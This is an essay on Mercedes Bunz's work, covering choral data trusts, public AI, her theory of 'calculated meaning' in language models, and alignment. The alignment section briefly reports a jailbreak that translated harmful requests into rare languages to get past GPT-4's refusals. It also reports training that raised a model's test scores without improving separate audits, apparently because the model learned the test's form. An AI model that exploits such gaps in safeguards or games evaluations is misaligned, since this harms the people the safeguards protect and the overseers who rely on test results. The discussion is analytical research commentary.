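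For *The Call*, a Serpentine exhibition that opened in autumn 2024, the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst composed a songbook specially for training AI, and 15 community choirs from across the UK recorded it. The artists worked with researchers from the French music institute IRCAM and engineers from the company Stability AI to train the models, according to *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (2024), a paper by Bunz, Jäger, Jennifer Ding and Victoria Ivanova on the singers' attitudes.

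Under the Data Trust Experiment, the singers decide together how others may use a model trained on their voices, and a trustee they elect acts for them. Herndon and Dryhurst explain in an interview in Andrews and Hawcroft's collection *Why technology needs artists* (2025) that a community can bargain over its data where an individual cannot. Their argument rests on the same view of collective data that Bunz had put to the Lords, but she had wanted the state to look after the data, and her testimony included no way for the people in a dataset to control it.

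Jäger and Bunz draw three lessons in the same collection. Asking each person to opt in or out is not enough, and organisers also have to build relationships and find out what contributors want. Legal agreements can let a group negotiate its rights together, although current law mostly deals with individuals. Cultural institutions can act as trusted intermediaries between contributors and AI developers.

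The third lesson is the least well supported. The singers had volunteered for an art project, unlike patients whose records a hospital already holds, and the gallery that organised the project was judging its own performance. Herndon and Dryhurst are more careful, calling a choir "a relatively safe space" in which to experiment before anyone tries this with health data.

With BRAID's support, Bunz chaired Serpentine's *Art x AI*, a public discussion of the experiment. Serpentine's *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* followed in February 2025, with contributions from King's researchers. Jäger and Bunz report that Google DeepMind, the Information Commissioner's Office and two government departments attended presentations of the results. One of them, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, invited Serpentine to give evidence to a planned consultation on data trusts, which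 shows official interest but not a change in policy.

The choirs are a small example of public AI, meaning AI systems, datasets and infrastructure that people build or govern for the public interest rather than mainly for private profit. Jäger and Bunz want museums, galleries and archives to see themselves as stewards of valuable datasets, and they think national institutions could act as go-betweens in other sectors too. On Severin Matusek's podcast on culture and technology, Bunz called for public AI and open datasets to counter the dominance of a few companies. She thinks AI is neither a saviour nor a devil, and that the fear of machines replacing human work hides a deeper anxiety about a financial system out of control. People can reasonably fear both, though, since a publicly owned model could also do a translator's job.

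She was still working on the question in May 2026, when she spoke at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. Her profile there lists "how to advance PublicAI" among her current subjects. The hardest part is the computing power. A gallery can collect good data and treat its contributors fairly, but no cultural institution can afford the data centres needed to train a leading model. Even the choirs' much smaller models needed engineers from a private company.

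## Calculated meaning: her account of AI language and the difficulty of alignment

Alongside her work on policy, Bunz has spent several years on the theoretical question of what a machine produces when it writes. She calls it calculated meaning, because the machine computes it from data, and distinguishes it from the meaning people make when they communicate. She put the idea in the title of an article in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. In 2026 she applied it to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values and intentions.

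### How a machine calculates with words

Inside a model, each word has a vector, a list of numbers that stands for it. The simplest way to get such a list is to count. Words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar company, and distributional semantics is the approach that represents a word's meaning by the contexts in which the word occurs. (Bunz writes "distributed semantics".)

A toy example, which is an illustration and not hers, shows the principle. Suppose someone goes through a few texts and counts how often three words occur near "river" and near "loan":

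| Word | Near "river" | Near "loan" |
|---|---|---|
| shore | 5 | 0 |
| credit | 0 | 5 |
| bank | 4 | 4 |

Each row is a vector, which one can draw as an arrow on a graph. Words with similar uses have arrows that point in similar directions. To measure this, one multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both arrows. The result, the cosine similarity, is 0 for "shore" and "credit", which share no contexts. For "shore" and "bank", the products add up to 20 and the lengths are 5 and about 5.66, so the similarity is about 0.71. "Bank" and "credit" have the same score. The counts place "bank" halfway between water and money without anyone having given the program a definition of either.

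A language model's vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries and come from training rather than from this kind of counting. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well, but the result still depends on which words occur together. *Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026), which Bunz co-signed, describes these vectors as a way of encoding "highly sophisticated co-occurrence statistics".

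The model also changes a word's vector to fit the sentence. Given "the bank refused her credit", it starts with a general vector for "bank" and mixes in information from the other words, giving more weight to the relevant ones. Engineers call this self-attention. In the toy example, averaging "bank" with "credit" gives (2, 4.5), which has a similarity of about 0.91 to "credit" and 0.41 to "shore". Real models learn how to weight the words and repeat this step through many layers. They then compute a probability for each possible next piece of text, choose one and repeat the process. *Computation and its Connotations*, on the philosophy blog deontologistics, describes a tension between these two sides of meaning, the fixed relations between words and the tendency of an unfinished message towards its completion.

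### From misunderstanding to generated writing

Bunz introduced the idea in *The calculation of meaning* (2019), writing about AI systems in general, some of which had begun to make or replace institutional decisions. She asked whether people had accepted these systems too early because of a misunderstanding. She took her framework from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who distinguished technical objects from aesthetic ones. A technical object can work in many places, whereas an aesthetic object belongs where it is, as a monument belongs to its square. Bunz suggested that because handling meaning has traditionally been a matter of culture, people may mistake a system that calculates meaning for an aesthetic object and imagine that it is already "integrated" into the world.

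That may explain why people trust a chatbot, but it explains less about a welfare office, which can buy a scoring system simply because it is cheaper than caseworkers.

A year later, in *Aesthetics of New AI*, Bunz (2020) claimed more broadly that technology follows "its own, alien logic". She drew on the theorist Luciana Parisi's work on Chaitin's constant, a number that mathematicians can define exactly but no program can compute in full. Parisi treats such limits as signs of a kind of thought peculiar to algorithms. Bunz also saw this alienness as productive, because it could "set up a truly different frame" in which a new world appears.

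On 26 October 2022, five weeks before the release of ChatGPT, Bunz spoke at Cambridge about what AI was doing to writing. Her doctoral thesis had dealt with storing and transmitting. In the announcement by CRASSH (2022), the university's humanities research centre, she described AI as a new technical ability that adds the calculation of meaning to these two. "Kittler would be excited", she wrote. His own definition of media already included processing data, so he might have been less surprised than she expected. AI was new in producing output that people could read as meaning.

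The talk was also political. Bunz was interested in the kind of person that writing had created, the power that depends on writing, and people's resistance to that power. She asked how calculation was changing what the philosopher Hannah Arendt called the human artifice, the durable world of made things that people share. The question matters in practice because a citizen who appeals against an official letter assumes that somebody wrote it and had reasons.

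In November 2022 she gave one of the annual lectures of the Goethe-Institut in London, which Eva Jäger moderated. She discussed work by Harvey and Parrish, whom the Creative AI Lab supports, and by Memo Akten, Refik Anadol and Stephanie Dinkins. The Goethe-Institut's *The Culture Of Artificial Intelligence* reports that she thought AI could assist people with its intelligence, "albeit not human intelligence", and that she saw in the artists' work a profound misunderstanding of "the culture of AI". The mistake she had identified in 2019 was taking AI for culture. If the institute's wording follows hers, by 2022 she thought that AI had its own culture, which people misunderstood.

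The title of her 2025 chapter, "Thinking Through Generated Writing", suggests a narrower subject, the text that language models produce. The chapter appears in *Thinking with AI*, a collection by the literary scholar Bajohr (2025), who wants scholars to think with AI instead of only writing about it. Machine learning concepts can help them reconsider old questions about meaning and representation. In such a project, a language model is useful even to someone who never wants to use one, because comparing its sentences with human ones raises the question of what human language depends on.

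### Words without things

Bunz's fullest answer is "On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things". She gave it as a talk at King's on 15 October 2025, and the journal *Critical Inquiry* published it as an article in 2026. The title turns around *How to Do Things with Words*, J. L. Austin's lectures on utterances that are also actions, such as promises. From the summary that Bunz (2026), in *on the calculation of meaning or doing words without things*, posted on her website, one can set out the argument like this:

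1. Language models calculate meaning from form alone, meaning the patterns in text, without any relation to the things the text is about.
2. When people communicate, things help to calibrate the meaning of their words, in fiction as well as in nonfiction.
3. Calculated meaning therefore differs in kind from communicated meaning, even where the texts look alike.

Calibrating a statement means checking it against the world and correcting it if it is wrong. If someone says that the bank is closed and a friend tries the door and finds it open, the speaker has to take the sentence back. Text statistics contain many sentences about closed banks but no way to check whether a bank is closed.

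Bunz draws on the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the literary scholar Bill Brown to explain the role of things. Putnam's most famous example is a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. Its inhabitants also call the liquid "water", and before anyone knew chemistry they had the same thoughts about it as people on Earth. Yet their word means something else, because the liquid is different. Putnam concluded that meaning is not only in the head. Brown, who studies objects in literature, observed that people notice the thing in an object when it stops working for them, as when a drill breaks.

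Fiction is the harder case, since a novelist describes drills that never existed. Bunz took inspiration from *Fictional Truth* (1990), in which the critic Michael Riffaterre asked how readers can find truth in a story they know is invented. He looked for the answer more in the text's devices than in its resemblance to reality. If he is right, human writing also relies heavily on form, which makes the contrast with a language model less sharp. A defender of Bunz could draw on Brown to reply that readers bring their memories of real drills that jammed to the invented one.

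Bunz calls generated writing a new mode of production with its own strengths, concerns and "needs for care". In an interview with Robin Manley, Leif Weatherby, another contributor to Bajohr's collection, attacks "remainder humanists", who respond to every new ability of machines by saying that people do the same thing better or "more truly". His criticism applies only partly to Bunz, because she does not rank human and generated language, although she does hold that only human language is connected with things.

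Some scholars in the humanities would question that connection even for people. Structuralist linguists held that a word gets its meaning from its differences from other words, and a model that has learned those differences has arguably learned much of the language. In *Does Writing have a Future?*, Gunkel (2025) uses language models to show the limits of logocentrism, the belief that words are secondary to a thought or reality behind them. His position is hard to reconcile with Bunz's, because she holds that people calibrate words against things.

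### Can a model's words refer?

Bunz calls it a "well-known fact" that language models work from form alone. This was roughly true of the early ones, which trained only on text. Developers now also train leading models on images, so a model can connect the word "river" with patterns of light that a camera recorded at a river. Models also act through tools. When a coding agent runs its program and gets an error message, that result depends on whether the program works, not on which words usually follow others.

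One can object that an image is only more data to the model, which turns it into vectors just as it does text. But the eye also sends the brain only signals. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea makes the more general point that no single part of a language model has intentions, but neither does any single neuron, and people still have them. A description of the mechanism cannot settle the question alone.

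In 2024 the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argued in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that text alone may be enough for a model's words to refer to things, because the text has a history. People who had encountered rivers wrote about them, and this history may be enough for the model's word "river" to refer to rivers. Their argument relies on a philosophical tradition that Putnam helped to found. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which experts could tell the difference. Perhaps a model can borrow reference in the same way from the people whose writing it trained on.

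Putnam himself would probably have resisted this for a model trained only on text. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) he imagined a machine that converses about apples but cannot perceive them. It would talk the same way if every apple disappeared, so he denied that it was referring to apples. Putnam, unlike the machine, could ask someone to show him an elm. His argument supports Bunz on the early models but is much harder to use against a system with a camera.

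Bunz's wording has changed in a way that partly answers these objections. King's College London's announcement of the 2025 talk, *On The Calculation of Meaning, Or Doing Words Without Things*, is about large language models in general and describes calculated meaning as "fundamentally unlike" meaning produced in communication. In the published summary, she limits the comparison to the first generation of models built on the transformer, the network design that uses self-attention. She also writes that calculated meaning "sits fundamentally differently in our world", which is a claim about its place among people and things more than about its inner nature. This limit to early models makes her premise easier to defend but leaves out the models most people use today. A May 2026 workshop listed on her King's College London profile extended the question of how meaning arises to current models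 and to images.

Her conclusion can survive without the premise about form if we separate the different senses of "meaning". anotherpanacea lists several, including successful reference and communicative intention. A model's words may refer to something even if nobody intends anything by them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The fares existed, so the chatbot's words arguably referred to something, but nobody at the airline had meant the offer, and the tribunal had to decide who was responsible for it. A clerk writing a letter would have intended what it said, and giving models better cameras will not remove that difference.

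### Do models interpret?

*Computational Hermeneutics*, which Bunz co-authored with more than 30 others, seems at first to contradict her. Hermeneutics is the theory and practice of interpretation, and Kommers and colleagues argue that generative AI systems "do" interpretation. They call these systems "context machines" because they have to work out from context which word or pixel is relevant next. They compare self-attention to the hermeneutic circle, in which a reader uses each line to understand the whole poem and the whole poem to understand each line.

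*Computational hermeneutics* adds that models do not interpret as humans do, and it warns against crediting them with human intentions. To that extent it is consistent with Bunz's own position, though she describes how generated language differs from human language and the joint paper describes what the calculation achieves. The journal version credits her with drafting and editing, as it does many of her co-authors, but being named on a paper with so many authors is limited evidence of what she thinks about each sentence.

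Kommers and colleagues move between two senses of "context" that Bunz's distinction depends on keeping apart. For a historian, the context of *Huckleberry Finn* includes nineteenth-century America, while for a language model it is the surrounding text and whatever its parameters retain from training. Kommers and colleagues also stress that people and machines create interpretations together, which makes it hard to say where calculation ends and communication begins. Bunz seems aware of this difficulty, because in a longer version of the *Critical Inquiry* abstract she calls for a more detailed understanding of the "transactional border" between calculation and communication.

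Ambiguity is a good test of how far the comparison with human interpreters holds. Kommers and colleagues say that a model preserves uncertainty because it assigns probabilities to several possible continuations. But a pun keeps two senses in one word, which is different from choosing between two words. Making Science Public's *Polysemy, pragmatics and puppetry* (2026) discusses the claim, made in a paper on "ambiguity collapse", that language models destroy multiple meanings that people use productively in jokes and arguments. The toy vectors can either keep or lose ambiguity, because the general vector for "bank" is equally close to both senses and the sentence then moves it towards one.

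The joint paper ends with practical advice on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Kommers and colleagues want tests that run over several exchanges, include the people who use the system and take account of cultural context. No single score can settle whether Andy Warhol's soup cans criticise consumerism or celebrate it. Their reasoning also applies to alignment. Users have different values, the people who wrote the training texts disagreed with one another, and groups may disagree about whether something is a bias or a value. Developers who want to align a model with human values therefore have to decide whose values to use.

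### Alignment and vector culture

Bunz gave her inaugural lecture, "Culture as Calculation", on 11 June 2026, four years after becoming professor. King's live-streamed it, but only the abstract seems to be publicly available. According to the abstract, she drew on the safety practices of leading AI companies and on interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model when it produces an output. She examined why alignment "remains a task difficult to resolve" and argued that efforts to control harmful outputs reveal something deeper about calculated language.

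Her theory suggests a connection that the abstract does not spell out. A person who has promised not to help anyone make a bomb will refuse in every language she speaks, because the promise is about bombs, not particular words. Developers train a model on examples of refusal, and the training may affect its responses to some phrasings more than others. In 2023 researchers at Brown University got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu, which are rare in training data.

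Two results from the AI company Anthropic help show how far such an explanation goes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports experiments with older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

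The failure of direct training looks like what Bunz's theory would predict, since the model seems to have learned the form of the test. The success of the other methods is harder for her theory to explain. Advice, principles and stories are also text, yet their effect carried over to situations quite unlike the training. A model can apparently acquire some general dispositions from words, even if it lacks contact with things.

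Later in 2026 Anthropic's Jack Lindsey gave a less hopeful assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This supports Bunz's judgement that alignment is difficult, but it does not show that calculated language is the reason. Developers can cover only a small part of the situations a model will encounter, which would be a problem for any learning system. People, too, can be honest at work and dishonest about their taxes. Testing her explanation would require comparing models trained on text alone with similar models that have more experience of images and tools, to see whether the latter are easier to align.

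The lecture also widened her subject from language to culture. Bunz argued that the humanities studied "symbolic culture" in the twentieth century and now have to understand "vector culture", which people and machines produce through such calculation. A red traffic light belongs to symbolic culture because its meaning is a convention that anyone can look up and a government can change. A vector consists of numbers that no one agreed on and no dictionary lists, and they have meaning only in relation to other vectors. *Vector Theory* (Berry, 2026) describes a similar break within computing. Kittler assumed that all software rested on operations that somebody could in principle read and trace. Berry writes that the hidden layer in today's models is a structure of numerical weights.

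Interpretability researchers are trying to make that layer readable, which is close to what Bunz asks of the humanities. Lindsey reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that his team was turning to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text was going better. Anthropic already used such tools to monitor its models, although the tools were not reliable enough to be the main defence.

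Translating vectors into sentences crosses the border between calculation and communication that Bunz wants researchers to study. It also raises an old problem of interpretation, because a fluent sentence about what a model is doing may describe the underlying numbers poorly. Literary scholars are familiar with plausible readings that turn out to be wrong, but they usually check a reading against a text that everyone can see. To check these sentences, they would need help from engineers, who can change the numbers and observe whether the model's behaviour changes as the sentence predicts.
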